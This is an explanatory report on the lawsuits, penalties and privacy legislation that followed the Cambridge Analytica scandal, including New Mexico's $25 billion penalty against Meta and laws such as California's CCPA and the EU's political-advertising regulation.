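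Facebook still appealed. It disputed that British users' data had reached Cambridge Analytica and accused the ICO of bias. In June 2019 a tribunal ordered the ICO to disclose documents about how it had reached its decision, and the ICO appealed against that order. The two sides settled in October. Facebook paid the full £500,000 but admitted no liability, could keep the documents the ICO had already disclosed, and did not have to change anything under the settlement.

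Australia's privacy commissioner sued Facebook in March 2020. Only 53 people in Australia had installed Kogan's app, but it could have obtained the data of 311,127. Facebook spent three years unsuccessfully disputing whether an Australian court could hear a case against its American parent company. In December 2024, Meta agreed to a A$50 million compensation scheme, again without admitting liability, and the commissioner dropped the case.

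The scheme was open to people who had used Facebook in Australia between November 2013 and December 2015 and had installed the app or had a friend who did. Those who could show a specific loss could claim for it, while others could get a smaller payment for general concern or embarrassment. If all 311,127 people had claimed, the average payment would have been about A$160. The money went to the people affected, unlike in the American and British cases. But the agreement compensated them for what had happened ten years earlier and did little to govern what Meta did next.

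In Canada, the federal privacy commissioner and his counterpart in British Columbia concluded in April 2019 that Facebook had broken privacy law. About 622,000 Canadians may have been affected. Facebook rejected the findings and most of the recommendations. The federal commissioner had no power to fine companies or give them orders, so in February 2020 he asked the Federal Court to overrule Facebook.

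The commissioner lost in 2023. The judge complained of an "evidentiary vacuum", because the commissioner had offered no expert evidence and no testimony from users about what they had understood. In September 2024, the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the decision. It held that a court could judge for itself whether a reasonable person would have understood what they were agreeing to. The friends of Kogan's quiz-takers had never had the chance to agree. The court also cited Zuckerberg's remark to the US Senate that most people probably did not read all of Facebook's terms. It found that Facebook had failed both to get meaningful consent and to protect people's data. The court invited the two sides to agree on a remedy, but Meta took the case to the Supreme Court of Canada instead.

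Canada's competition regulator got a quicker result by treating the matter as misleading advertising. As with the FTC, the rule regulators could enforce was about what Facebook told people. In May 2020, Facebook agreed to pay C$9 million, plus C$500,000 in costs, over claims it had made between 2012 and 2018 about users' control of their information. It also promised not to make false or misleading claims about how it disclosed personal information.

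## Why were lawsuits still producing large penalties in 2026?

Lawsuits over Cambridge Analytica were still producing large penalties in 2026 because the FTC's 2019 settlement resolved only the federal government's claims, and courts took years to decide who else could sue and for what. Users, shareholders and state attorneys general each had a different legal claim based on the same events. Most of the completed cases settled for sums Meta could easily afford. New Mexico refused to settle, went to trial in September 2026 and won a $25 billion penalty, which a higher court may well reduce.

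| Who sued | The alleged wrong | Who gets the money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users, in California | Facebook shared their information without permission | Users who filed claims | $725 million settlement, 2022 |
| Shareholders, in Delaware | Directors let the company break the 2012 consent order | Meta itself | $190 million settlement, July 2025 |
| Shareholders, in California | Facebook misled investors about misuse of data | People who had bought shares | Still in court in August 2026 |
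| District of Columbia | Facebook misled consumers | The District, if it wins | Revived on appeal, July 2025 |
| 46 states and two territories | State claims over Cambridge Analytica | Those states and territories | $459.3 million settlement, August 2026 |
| New Mexico | Facebook misled the public in 26 statements | The state, for school buildings and similar projects | $25 billion penalty, October 2026; Meta plans to appeal |

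### Users and what they had agreed to

The federal courts combined most of the users' lawsuits before one judge in San Francisco, Vince Chhabria. Facebook argued that people had no privacy interest in anything they had shown to their friends. Chhabria rejected this in September 2019, holding that people who share something with a limited audience keep a right to privacy in it. He also held that they could sue over the loss of that privacy without showing that it had cost them money.

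Consent was a harder problem for the users. California law required Chhabria to treat them as if they had read Facebook's terms, although he acknowledged that almost none of them had. From about 2009, the terms had said that friends' apps could obtain a user's information, so people who joined after that had legally agreed to this sharing, while earlier users could still sue over it. Both groups could sue over sharing that the terms had not properly explained, such as the special access Facebook gave to favoured apps and device makers. The Canadian appeals court that ruled against Facebook in 2024 was more generous to users because it asked what a reasonable person would have understood.

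In December 2022, Meta agreed to pay $725 million to settle the case, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement covered anyone in the United States who had used Facebook between May 2007 and December 2022, probably more than 250 million people, though EPIC's *Meta Fined $25 Billion by New Mexican Court for Violating Privacy* describes the case as one about 87 million users' data. About 18 million people made successful claims. Their payments averaged about $29 and began in September 2025, more than seven years after the scandal broke.

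The lawsuit also produced evidence about how Facebook kept its data. At a hearing in March 2022, a Facebook engineering director said he did not believe any single person could say where the company stored all its data on a user. Facebook had resisted giving the users' lawyers the data it held on their own clients. In February 2023, two months after the settlement, Chhabria ordered Meta and its law firm, Gibson Dunn, to pay about $925,000 in sanctions for what he called a "sustained, concerted, bad-faith effort" to obstruct the other side. According to Kint, he thought they had been trying to push the users into settling for less. The sanctions were roughly an eighth of one percent of the settlement, so if the obstruction did reduce the settlement, it probably saved Meta far more than that.

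### Shareholders and what the directors knew

The Delaware case was a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue on a company's behalf, usually because its directors are unlikely to sue themselves. The shareholders accused Zuckerberg, Sandberg and other current and former directors and officers of knowingly letting Facebook break the 2012 consent order. They wanted the defendants to repay the company more than $8 billion, mainly for the FTC penalty and legal costs.

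They also alleged that the board had paid the FTC billions more than necessary to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. To prove this, they had to argue that $5 billion was too much, whereas Chopra, one of the two FTC commissioners who voted against the settlement, had argued that it was too little. He also believed, however, that releasing Zuckerberg was a valuable part of the deal for Facebook. The defendants denied wrongdoing.

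The trial began on July 16, 2025, and the two sides settled the next day, when board member Marc Andreessen was due to testify. Zuckerberg had not yet testified. The $190 million settlement was about 2.4% of what the shareholders had wanted, and it went to Meta because they had sued on the company's behalf. Because the case settled, the court never ruled on whether Meta had overpaid the FTC to protect Zuckerberg.

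In January 2025, before the trial, the Delaware court sanctioned Sandberg for deleting messages from a personal email account that she had used under a pseudonym. The judge thought the messages were probably relevant to the case. As a penalty, he required her to prove her defences to a higher standard than usual.

The California shareholders sued on their own behalf, saying they had paid too much for their shares because Facebook's reports described misuse of data as something that might happen, when Kogan had already passed data to Cambridge Analytica. The SEC had made the same allegation in 2019 but needed to show only negligence, while private investors suing for fraud must show that a company knew its statements were misleading or was reckless about whether they were.

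The trial judge dismissed the investors' case three times. In 2023, the federal appeals court in San Francisco revived part of it, holding that a company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. The court also let the investors seek compensation for the falls in Facebook's share price in March and July 2018. Facebook appealed to the Supreme Court, which heard arguments in November 2024 and dismissed the appeal 16 days later in one sentence that gave no reason. Kint thinks the justices probably dismissed it because they found it unclear what Facebook had known. The dismissal left the appeals court's ruling in place and allowed the case to continue, but it did not endorse the court's reasoning.

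The damages in this case could still be very large, even if the scandal caused only part of the July fall, which wiped out about $120 billion of Facebook's market value in a day. But the investors would have to separate the scandal's effect from that of the other reasons Facebook gave for slower growth, and that will be difficult.

The SEC had also questioned Zuckerberg under oath in 2019. The public did not see the transcript until 2022, after someone sued the agency under the Freedom of Information Act. According to Kint, it revealed that Zuckerberg had deleted a reference to Cambridge Analytica from his prepared remarks for a public video in 2017. Facebook had known for well over a year by then that Kogan had broken its rules. The deletion shows that Zuckerberg's draft mentioned the firm months before the scandal, but it does not prove that he was hiding what Facebook knew.

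### Two ways for a state to sue

A state attorney general enforcing a consumer-protection law usually does not have to prove that anyone lost money, only that the company made statements likely to mislead consumers. This made these laws much better suited to the scandal than laws that require proof of a loss.

The District of Columbia's attorney general sued Facebook in December 2018. The case revealed the September 2015 emails in which Facebook employees called Cambridge Analytica "sketchy". In 2023, a judge threw the case out because he thought Facebook had told users clearly enough what apps could collect. The District's appeals court revived the case in July 2025 and, according to Kint, also revived an effort to hold Zuckerberg personally responsible.

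Most states settled instead. In late August 2026, Meta signed a 130-page agreement resolving their claims that its platforms had harmed children. Kint found the word "Cambridge" in it 45 times, because Meta had also agreed to pay $459,293,017.80 to settle claims over Cambridge Analytica.

Reports differ on the size of the whole deal. Kint reports $17 billion and 52 signatories, counting both states and territories, and Smalley also reports roughly $17 billion. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reports $18 billion and 48 states, all but New Mexico and Florida. Both counts can be right if the other four signatories were territories or the District of Columbia. Kint links to the settlement and breaks down its Cambridge Analytica section, so $17 billion seems the safer figure. That section covers 46 states and two territories, so a few signatories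 were not part of it.

In return, those states released Meta from claims related to Cambridge Analytica, including future claims based on facts not yet known. If someone later finds that another developer sold data on millions of people, these states may have no case against Meta. The same objection applies to the FTC's decision in 2019 to give up claims over unknown breaches of its order. Most states can no longer sue, but the release did not bind New Mexico, Florida or the investors in California, so Kint goes too far in saying it leaves the company "effectively immune".

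The Cambridge Analytica money was less than 3% of the deal, or less than $2 for each resident of the states that shared it. The states had reason to accept this amount because the events were at least eight years old, the District's case had shown that a judge could find Facebook's disclosures adequate, and the children's claims were worth far more. The amount looks worse compared with what happened in New Mexico two months later.

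### New Mexico's case

New Mexico sued Facebook in 2021 under its Unfair Practices Act. The Act covers a false or misleading statement that "may, tends to or does" deceive someone, made in connection with selling goods or services. The state therefore had to prove that Facebook's statements were misleading, but not that any particular person had believed them.

The trial opened in Santa Fe in September 2026. Jurors considered 29 public statements by Zuckerberg, Sandberg and others, which the state had grouped into five categories: users' control of their data, misinformation, hate speech, equal enforcement of Facebook's rules, and the promised investigation of apps. On September 25, they found that 26 of the statements were wilful violations. They also found an "unconscionable" practice in each of the five categories, meaning that Facebook had taken advantage of people's lack of knowledge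 to a grossly unfair degree. *Potential $219 billion penalty* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that jurors sided with the state on 31 of 34 questions, which matches the 26 statements plus the five practices.

The 26 statements run from May 24, 2010, to August 18, 2021, according to EconoTimes' *New Mexico Judge Orders Meta to Pay $25 Billion Over Facebook Conduct* (2026). On the first date, The Washington Post published an article in which Zuckerberg wrote, "We do not and never will sell any of your information to anyone."

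It is unclear whether any of the 29 statements came from Zuckerberg's 2018 testimony to Congress, because news reports describe them by category and do not list them all. The state did not need the testimony to sue over the app investigation, since Zuckerberg had already promised the investigation in a Facebook post. Relying on the post was probably also less legally risky. Meta could have argued that answering a senator's question is not part of selling a service, or that the Constitution protects what people tell a legislature.

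Judge Francis Mathew then had to set the penalty. In his judgment of October 21, he found that Facebook had kept making promises about privacy, misinformation and hate speech after its own staff recognised that it could not keep them. Senior executives had overseen the writing of a "song sheet" to coordinate the company's public statements. Hendricks also reports that Mathew quoted a private email from Zuckerberg about a change to privacy settings: "Give them a chance to change their privacy settings but obviously don't encourage it." According to MediaPost's *Meta Fined $25B Over Privacy, Content Moderation* (2026), the judge wrote that the wrongdoing went to "the heart of Facebook's core business practices" because it affected how the company attracted and kept users.

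This is separate from New Mexico's child-safety case against Meta, which the state filed in December 2023 and which does not concern Cambridge Analytica. In March 2026, a jury in that case found 75,000 violations of the same Act and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. In August, a judge ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay another $567 million to remedy harm to young people's mental health. The New Mexico Department of Justice puts the total at $942 million.

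### How 26 statements became 43.9 million violations

The privacy penalty is so much larger because jurors could record one violation for every New Mexican whom a statement could reasonably have been expected to reach. A single statement could therefore produce up to 2.1 million violations, the state's population, even though Facebook had only about 1.4 million active users there. The state argued that Facebook's public statements had deceived everyone, including people without accounts, and the jury agreed about some of the statements.

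The total was 43,899,720 violations, or an average of nearly 1.7 million per statement and about 21 per resident. The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026), which cites the judgment by page, gives the judge's calculation:

43,899,720 × $5,000 = $219,498,600,000

Some reports give 43,899,725 violations because they include the five unconscionable practices. These would have added only $25,000.

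Mathew held that the law justified the full $219.5 billion penalty but reduced it to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, and Meta had proposed no more than $3.45 billion. The $25 billion penalty is the largest fine Meta has faced, according to PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026). It equals about five months of the company's 2025 profit, or nearly $12,000 for each resident of New Mexico.

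Mathew's rate was about a hundred times the $5.56 per violation in the FTC's settlement, which counted page views rather than people who might have seen a statement.

Different methods of counting would have given very different penalties:

| Method | Violations | At $5,000 each | At about $570 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jury's count | 43.9 million | $219.5 billion | $25 billion |
| All 26 statements, but only active users | Up to 36.4 million | $182 billion | $20.7 billion |
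| Only the statements about the app investigation | 18.1 million | $90.5 billion | $10.3 billion |
| Each active user once | 1.4 million | $7 billion | $0.8 billion |

Leaving out people who did not use Facebook would reduce the maximum penalty only slightly, but counting each person only once would reduce it greatly. Even then, the maximum for this one small state would be more than the FTC obtained for the whole country.

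The table also shows that about 41% of the violations were statements about the app investigation, the subject most closely linked to Cambridge Analytica. The rest concerned other subjects, some only loosely connected to the scandal, such as how Facebook handled hate speech. Smalley's description of the $25 billion as a fine for privacy violations is therefore too narrow.

### Meta's objections and the state's replies

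Meta mainly objects that the state never proved anyone was misled. "The jury didn't make findings that any New Mexican heard or saw these statements," its lawyer Matthew Nicholson told Mathew on October 1, according to ABC News. Meta also argues that a consumer law cannot protect people who were not using its service. The state answers that the Act covers statements that tend to deceive, so it does not have to prove that anyone relied on them.

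The state has a good argument that Meta broke the law, and an attorney general could hardly enforce a law against misleading advertising if every case required millions of witnesses. But that does not make each person who might have seen a statement a separate violation. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, considers the count of violations the weakest part of the judgment. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University, who saw a lot of duplicate counting, asked, "How many times can a single person be duped by the same entity?" Both spoke to Knauth and Novak Jones (2026) for *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*. A third professor, Daryl Lim of Penn State Dickinson Law, cautioned that the size of the penalty alone would not be enough to overturn it, because state law allows a penalty for every wilful violation.

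Meta also says the penalty is unconstitutional. A fine violates the US Constitution if it is grossly disproportionate to the offence, and New Mexico's constitution separately bans excessive fines. Mathew's reduction of almost 90% may help the state, which can argue that he already took fairness into account. But reducing an implausibly large figure doesn't necessarily produce a reasonable one. If the state's courts uphold the penalty, Meta could take the constitutional question to the US Supreme Court.

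State courts have reduced some large consumer-protection penalties and mostly upheld others. In 2015, South Carolina's highest court reduced a penalty against a Johnson & Johnson company from $327 million to $124 million in a case over its marketing of an antipsychotic drug. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million of a $344 million penalty against the same group over pelvic mesh implants, removing only the violations based on sales conversations whose content the state had not proved. These cases do not bind New Mexico's courts, and both penalties were tiny by comparison, but they suggest that a court can uphold a verdict and still reject some of the violations counted.

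The strength of Meta's free speech objection probably depends on the type of statement. The First Amendment does not protect misleading claims about a commercial service, so "you control your data" is unlikely to be protected. Meta has a better argument about its statements on hate speech and misinformation. What counts as either is often a matter of opinion, and if states can penalise a company heavily for describing its moderation too favourably, they gain some influence over what it removes. An appeals court could accept this argument and still uphold the findings on privacy and the app investigation.

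The company also warned that a penalty as large as the state wanted would make businesses "flee New Mexico in droves", in a filing quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Blasts New Mexico Request For $40 Billion Fine* (2026). The state's lawyers had already argued, at the October 1 hearing, that Meta would change only if the amount was large enough to affect its share price. One of them urged Mathew to speak to the company "in the only language it understands", according to MediaPost's *New Mexico Wants Judge To Fine Meta At Least $35 Billion* (2026). The penalty at first failed the state's own test, as Meta's shares were trading 2% higher after the announcement. Investors may have expected a higher court to reduce the penalty, and were also waiting for the company's quarterly results that afternoon.

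### The appeal and the missing injunction

Meta has said it will appeal the penalty, and Knauth and Novak Jones expect it to challenge the verdict as well. By early December 2026, no reports said it had filed the appeal. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expects the process to take three or four years.

If Meta loses, waiting will be expensive because the judgment accrues 15% interest a year, or about $10.3 million a day. Without compounding, three or four years of interest would add $11 billion to $15 billion, bringing the total to roughly the $35 billion to $40 billion that the state first asked for. A court could reduce the penalty, but the high interest rate gives Meta a reason to consider settling.

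Facebook users will not receive any of the money directly. New Mexico's constitution reserves these penalties for school construction and other capital projects. Torrez said after the verdict that residents could still bring their own claims. But the $725 million settlement covered most of those who used Facebook, and they gave up many of their claims in it, whether or not they collected their $29.

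The state also wants an injunction, a court order that would control what Meta does in future. It has asked for an independent monitor, and Torrez's office plans to work with the court to notify the more than 350,000 New Mexicans whose data Kogan's app may have collected. Mathew postponed his decision on the injunction and asked for more written arguments, without setting a date. Until he rules, the judgment requires Meta to pay but not to change how it handles data.

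## Where were new binding rules adopted, and did the scandal cause them?

Britain, California and the European Union (EU) adopted new binding rules after the scandal broke, and 22 other US states later passed general privacy laws. The scandal led directly to only a few narrow rules, but it also helped a privacy campaign already under way in California and strengthened the case for EU limits on political advertising. It did not cause Europe's main data-protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU had adopted in 2016.

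The table ranks these laws by how strong the evidence of influence is:

| Law | Adopted | Did the scandal influence it? |
|---|---|---|
| British inspection powers | May 2018 | Directly: ministers added them to a pending bill after the regulator had to wait for a warrant |
| EU penalties for parties that exploit data misuse | March 2019 | Directly: the proposal came six months after the scandal and responded to it |
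| California Consumer Privacy Act | June 2018 | It contributed: the text names the scandal, but the campaign was more than two years old |
| EU regulation on political advertising | March 2024 | It contributed: the European Parliament had called for similar limits in a 2018 resolution on the scandal |
| EU Digital Services Act | October 2022 | It contributed a little, among many other causes |
| Later US state laws | 2021–2026 | Indirectly at most, through California |
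| GDPR | April 2016 | No: the timing was a coincidence |

### California's ballot measure

Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, began researching a privacy law around the end of 2015. He doubted the state legislature would stand up to large technology companies, so he planned to put the law directly to voters, which California allows. In *Testimony of Alastair Mactaggart* (2019), he told the US Senate that he had filed a first version in September 2017 and a revised one that October. He started collecting signatures in January 2018, two months before the scandal broke.

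He had reason to doubt the legislature. In 2017, Assemblymember Ed Chau had proposed a state version of the browsing-history rules that Congress had just repealed, but the bill stalled in the state senate that September.

Facebook, Google, AT&T, Comcast and Verizon each gave $200,000 to a committee fighting Mactaggart's measure. On April 11, as Zuckerberg finished testifying in Congress, news broke that Facebook would stop funding the committee. Mactaggart welcomed this as a change of heart, but the campaign against the measure said Facebook still opposed it and had not asked for its money back, according to CalMatters' *Facebook to stop spending money against California privacy measure* (2018).

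By May, Mactaggart had 629,000 signatures, more than the 366,000 he needed. He offered to withdraw the measure if the legislature passed an acceptable law by June 28, the deadline for withdrawal. Legislators had a strong reason to agree, because an ordinary law would be much easier to amend. Chander, Kaminski and McGeveran (2021) explain in *Catalyzing Privacy Law* that if voters approved the measure, changing it would take a 70% vote in each house, and any change would have to serve the measure's original purpose. Businesses also disliked the measure's broader rights to sue.

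Legislators replaced the text of Chau's stalled bill with a general privacy law. They passed it on June 28 by 73 votes to 0 and 36 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB375* (2018), and the governor signed it the same day. The new text had been public for less than a week. Under its last clause, the law would take effect only if Mactaggart withdrew his measure, which he did.

The preamble to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 375* (2018) mentions the scandal by name and the congressional hearings, and states that "tens of millions of people had their personal data misused". This is weak evidence of motive because legislators can add a topical reason to a bill they were going to pass anyway. But other evidence suggests that the scandal helped. Mactaggart's slides in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *CCPA Presentation to Senate Judiciary Committee* (2019) date his negotiations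 with legislators from April 2018, just after the story broke. In CalMatters' *My turn*, a commentary from that October, he wrote that the outcry had given his campaign "an unprecedented opportunity". He also wrote that the 629,000 people had signed "in the wake of that breach", which was an overstatement because he had been collecting signatures since January.

Rusch, who ran the consumer group CALPIRG, credited both the scandal and another recent reason for concern, the 2017 theft of personal data from the credit-reporting company Equifax.

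Chander and colleagues conclude that the legislature was reacting to the pressure Mactaggart had created, rather than recognising a problem on its own. That seems right. He could probably have got his measure onto the ballot without the scandal, because he was wealthy and had started early. But the scandal made it riskier for companies to campaign against privacy, which made a compromise more attractive to them. Without the ballot measure, the scandal would probably not have produced a law by June.

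### What California's law requires

From January 2020, Californians could ask a company what information it had about them, have it deleted and tell the company not to sell it. A company had to put a "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" link on its home page and needed permission to sell the data of anyone it knew was under 16. The law covered businesses that had revenue above $25 million, handled the data of at least 50,000 people, households or devices, or made at least half their revenue from selling data.

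The law's definition of personal information included inferences about someone's "psychological trends" and "predispositions", so a Californian could probably have used it to ask Cambridge Analytica for the personality profile it had on them.

The law might also have made Kogan's deal with the firm illegal. It defines a sale as making data available for money "or other valuable consideration". Facebook gave developers friends' data for free, but Mactaggart noted that it had required them to make it easy for their users to share content back to Facebook. If that counts as valuable consideration, Facebook was selling the data to Kogan, and he could not have resold it unless the friends had received explicit notice and a chance to refuse. Facebook could have replied that a quiz-taker had directed it to share the data. The law makes an exception for such sharing, but generally not if the recipient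 then sells the data, as Kogan did.

Collecting the data would have been easier to defend, because the law lets people opt out of sales but does not require companies to ask first. Very few people had changed the Facebook setting that controlled what their friends' apps could see, so few would probably have used another opt-out.

Only the state attorney general could enforce most of the law, with penalties of up to $7,500 for each intentional violation. A company had 30 days to fix a problem before it was liable. Individuals could sue for $100 to $750 each, but only over failures to secure certain sensitive data, such as Social Security numbers. Kogan's files contained names and page likes, and Facebook had given his app access to that data, so the people in the files could not have sued under this provision.

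Nicole Ozer of the American Civil Liberties Union, whom Mactaggart had thanked for helping with the law, said within hours that it "utterly fails" to provide the protection people had demanded, as IAPP's *California passes landmark privacy legislation* (2018) reported. In November 2020, voters approved a new ballot measure from Mactaggart that strengthened the rules and created a dedicated privacy regulator.

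### Weaker laws in other states

Most states that legislated later copied Virginia's law, which is weaker than California's. *Laboratories of Capture*, a study of seven states by the campaign group Issue One, found that lobbyists routinely supplied legislators with full bills resembling Virginia's. Chander and colleagues had expected California's law to become the minimum standard for other states. They had good evidence in 2019, when many states were considering bills modelled on it.

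The scandal therefore influenced these laws only indirectly. It helped California pass a law, which gave companies a reason to promote milder ones elsewhere. States also kept passing laws long after the scandal had left the news. They had passed 19 by the end of 2024 and added none in 2025, and Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont passed theirs in 2026.

These four laws bring the total to 23, one more than the 22 that members of Congress cited at a hearing on June 3. Byte Back (2026) counts 24 because it includes Florida, whose law applies only to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that also meet other tests.

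Most of the laws let people see, correct and delete their data, and opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising. Companies usually need consent to process sensitive data, which typically includes health, religion and precise location. The main differences are in how far companies must limit what they collect and how easily they can avoid penalties:

- Alabama exempts businesses with fewer than 500 employees if they do not sell personal data. Cambridge Analytica was small enough, and could have argued that it sold advice, not data.
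- Vermont applies its law to any business that handles the data of 35,000 residents and requires collection to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate". In 2024 its governor vetoed a bill that would have let people sue.
- Maryland limits companies to the data they need for a product or service that the person has asked for, and bans the sale of sensitive data.

None of the four state consumer privacy laws adopted in 2026 lets individuals sue. Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026), a law firm's guide, reports that the laws give companies 30 to 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can act, though Louisiana and Vermont will later end this grace period.

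EPIC's *States get failing grades for privacy laws, but tide may be turning* (2025) gave an F to eight of the 19 state privacy laws at the time and an A to none. EPIC wants stricter laws and grades accordingly. California received the highest grade, a B-plus, followed by Maryland with a B-minus, according to LexisNexis (2025).

### Would Kogan's collection be lawful under a typical state law?

Collecting the friends' data would probably have been lawful under a typical state law if Kogan had published an accurate privacy notice. GSR's data on about 30 million Americans would have been enough for such a law to apply in most states. But Kogan would not have needed the friends' consent to collect their names, birth dates, cities, political opinions and most of their page likes, because these are not usually classed as sensitive data. A like for "the Bible" might reveal someone's religion, and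 collecting that without consent would have been harder to justify.

The typical law limits collection much as the SECURE Data Act does, so Kogan could have relied on the broad purposes in his terms. The friends could have opted out of the sale only if they had known that a company called GSR had their data.

Maryland's law would very likely have prohibited GSR from collecting the friends' data. The friends had not asked GSR for any product or service, so it did not need their data to provide one.

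Kogan's false promise to quiz-takers that he would not download their names was already an illegal deceptive practice throughout the United States. The typical state law adds much less protection for the quiz-takers' friends, and it does not clearly prevent another platform from offering something like friend permissions.

### Two narrow rules that followed directly

Britain's Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, asked Cambridge Analytica for access to its records in early March 2018. The firm missed her deadline. On March 19 she announced that she would seek a warrant, but a judge did not grant it until March 23. In the meantime, people watched on television as crates left the building where the firm had its offices. A new data-protection bill was already before Parliament. Ministers amended it to let her inspect premises without notice in some cases and demand urgent information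 within 24 hours. They also made it a crime to destroy information she had requested. The bill became law that May.

The EU responded directly to the scandal with a rule for European political parties, which are alliances of national parties from across the EU. In September 2018, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed penalising any of these parties that deliberately used a breach of data-protection law to influence a European Parliament election. The EU adopted the rule in March 2019, in time for that May's election. A party that breaks it can lose 5% of its annual budget. The rule closely fits the scandal, but it covers only a few organisations and would not have applied to an American campaign.

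### Europe's general privacy law

The European Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012, almost two years before Kogan created his app. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and gave organisations two years to prepare. It took effect on May 25, 2018, six weeks after Zuckerberg testified, and the timing made it look like a response to the scandal.

Several of its duties bear on the case:

- Consent: An organisation needs a legal ground for using personal data. If it relies on consent, the consent must be specific and informed, and a quiz-taker cannot give it for an adult friend. Political opinions get extra protection.
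- Notice: An organisation that obtains data from someone other than the person concerned must normally tell that person within a month. GSR would have had to contact the friends, unless it could show that this would take a disproportionate effort.
- Default settings: Companies must set their products to use only the data necessary for each purpose. Facebook would have found it hard to justify sharing so much with friends' apps by default.
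- Breach reports: Companies must report most data breaches to a regulator within 72 hours of learning of them, although Facebook could have argued that Kogan's transfer was not a breach of its security.

The GDPR also covers organisations based in the EU when they use data about people elsewhere. GSR and SCL were British, and Britain was then in the EU, so the law would have protected the American voters in Kogan's files.

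But Europe already had many of these principles in a 1995 law. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had complained to Ireland's regulator in 2011 about apps getting data on users' friends, three years before Kogan recruited his quiz-takers. The GDPR's biggest change was much larger fines, up to 4% of worldwide revenue. In November 2022, Ireland fined Meta €265 million for breaking the GDPR's rules on product design and default settings, after scrapers used Meta's search and contact tools to match phone numbers to profiles.

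The GDPR may have helped California's law pass. Chander and colleagues point out that large companies were already paying to comply with European rules, so a state law would cost them less. *Data Privacy Law in Context* names the scandal, the GDPR and California's law as three events of 2018 that increased American interest in privacy legislation. All three happened within about four months, so their separate effects are hard to measure.

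### Political advertising in the EU

In October 2018, the European Parliament passed a resolution on Cambridge Analytica that called for a ban on profiling people for political purposes. The European Commission proposed a regulation on political advertising in November 2021, and the EU adopted it in March 2024. The final text does not mention Cambridge Analytica, and lawmakers were also worried about foreign interference. But the 2018 resolution is good evidence that the scandal contributed, because the regulation restricts much of what the Parliament objected to.

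Since October 10, 2025, the EU's regulation on political advertising has allowed advertisers to use personal data to target political ads online only if they collected the data from the person concerned and that person explicitly consented to this use. This rule would have barred the use of Kogan's data on quiz-takers' friends, even if the quiz-takers had agreed to everything. The regulation also bans profiling based on sensitive data, including political opinions. Each ad must have a label showing who paid for it and whether it was targeted. Fines can reach 6% of a company's annual worldwide revenue.

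Meta called the requirements unworkable and stopped carrying political, electoral and social-issue ads in the EU in early October 2025. Google had announced a similar decision in November 2024. The regulation allows political ads that meet its conditions, so it did not require either company to withdraw. Their withdrawal went further than the law in ending targeted political advertising on their services in the EU, but it also deprived small parties and charities of a cheap way to reach voters. Politicians can still post to their followers, and those posts do not need labels unless someone pays to promote them.

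The evidence that the scandal led to new rules is weaker for the Digital Services Act of 2022, a much broader law on how online platforms handle illegal content, advertising and risks to the public. The act does not name Cambridge Analytica, and it updated rules from 2000 that the EU had many reasons to revise. But several of its duties address problems the scandal exposed. Platforms may not target ads by profiling people with sensitive data, and the largest must assess the risks they pose to elections.

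The largest platforms must also give approved researchers access to data, access that many academics had lost when Facebook tightened its rules in 2018. To get non-public data, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, a condition Kogan would have failed. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had made it too hard for researchers to get even public data.

The following month, the Commission proposed loosening the GDPR to reduce costs for businesses. Companies would have to report only breaches that pose a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. They could also refuse requests from people who abuse their right to see their data for purposes other than protecting it. David Carroll, the American professor who demanded his file from SCL, mainly wanted to find out how a political firm had profiled him. That seems a legitimate data-protection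 purpose, but under the proposal a company in SCL's position could have tried to argue otherwise.

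## Why do some scandals lead to legislation and others not?

Scandals tend to lead to legislation when someone already has a workable proposal and those who would lose from it are few, weak or disgraced. Neither condition held for a general privacy law in 2018. Political scientists have several theories about how public alarm leads to legislation, and each explains part of what happened after Cambridge Analytica.

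### Why attention fades

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which experts usually know about a problem long before the public does. Then a dramatic event alarms people, who at first feel confident that the country can solve the problem. They gradually learn what a solution would cost and who benefits from leaving things alone. They get discouraged or bored, a newer issue takes over, and the old one enters a "twilight realm" of occasional attention.

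Downs thought a problem was especially likely to go through this cycle if it hurt a minority of people, arose from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and was no longer exciting. The Cambridge Analytica scandal fits fairly well. Kogan's app may have collected data on about a fifth of Americans, but few of them noticed any effect on their lives. The business that exposed their data also gave them a free social network. The exciting claim, that profiling had elected a president, looked weaker as more evidence came in.

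Downs expected agencies and programmes created at the peak of public concern to outlast it, and he thought parts of an old problem could become attached to a newer one. Cambridge Analytica became attached to child safety in this way in the states' 2026 settlement with Meta.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested Downs's idea on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas compared, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it. Reorganising an agency is only a rough sign of a change in policy, but the result supports Downs's view that governments don't simply forget an issue.

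Peters and Hogwood also noted that Downs did not make clear whether people discover the costs of a solution before or after the government acts. If the government acts first, an agency already exists to keep the issue alive when people discover the costs. Congress had passed nothing by the time companies and consumer groups were arguing over the cost of a privacy law. The main new federal duties that outlasted the public's interest were in the FTC's order, which bound only one company.

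### Windows and focusing events

John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* offers a different explanation, which Signé summarises in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (2026). Kingdon described three "streams" that usually run separately: problems that officials recognise, proposals that experts develop, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. Occasionally the streams meet in a "policy window", which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as often fleeting. A scandal can open a window, but this mainly helps people who already have a proposal.

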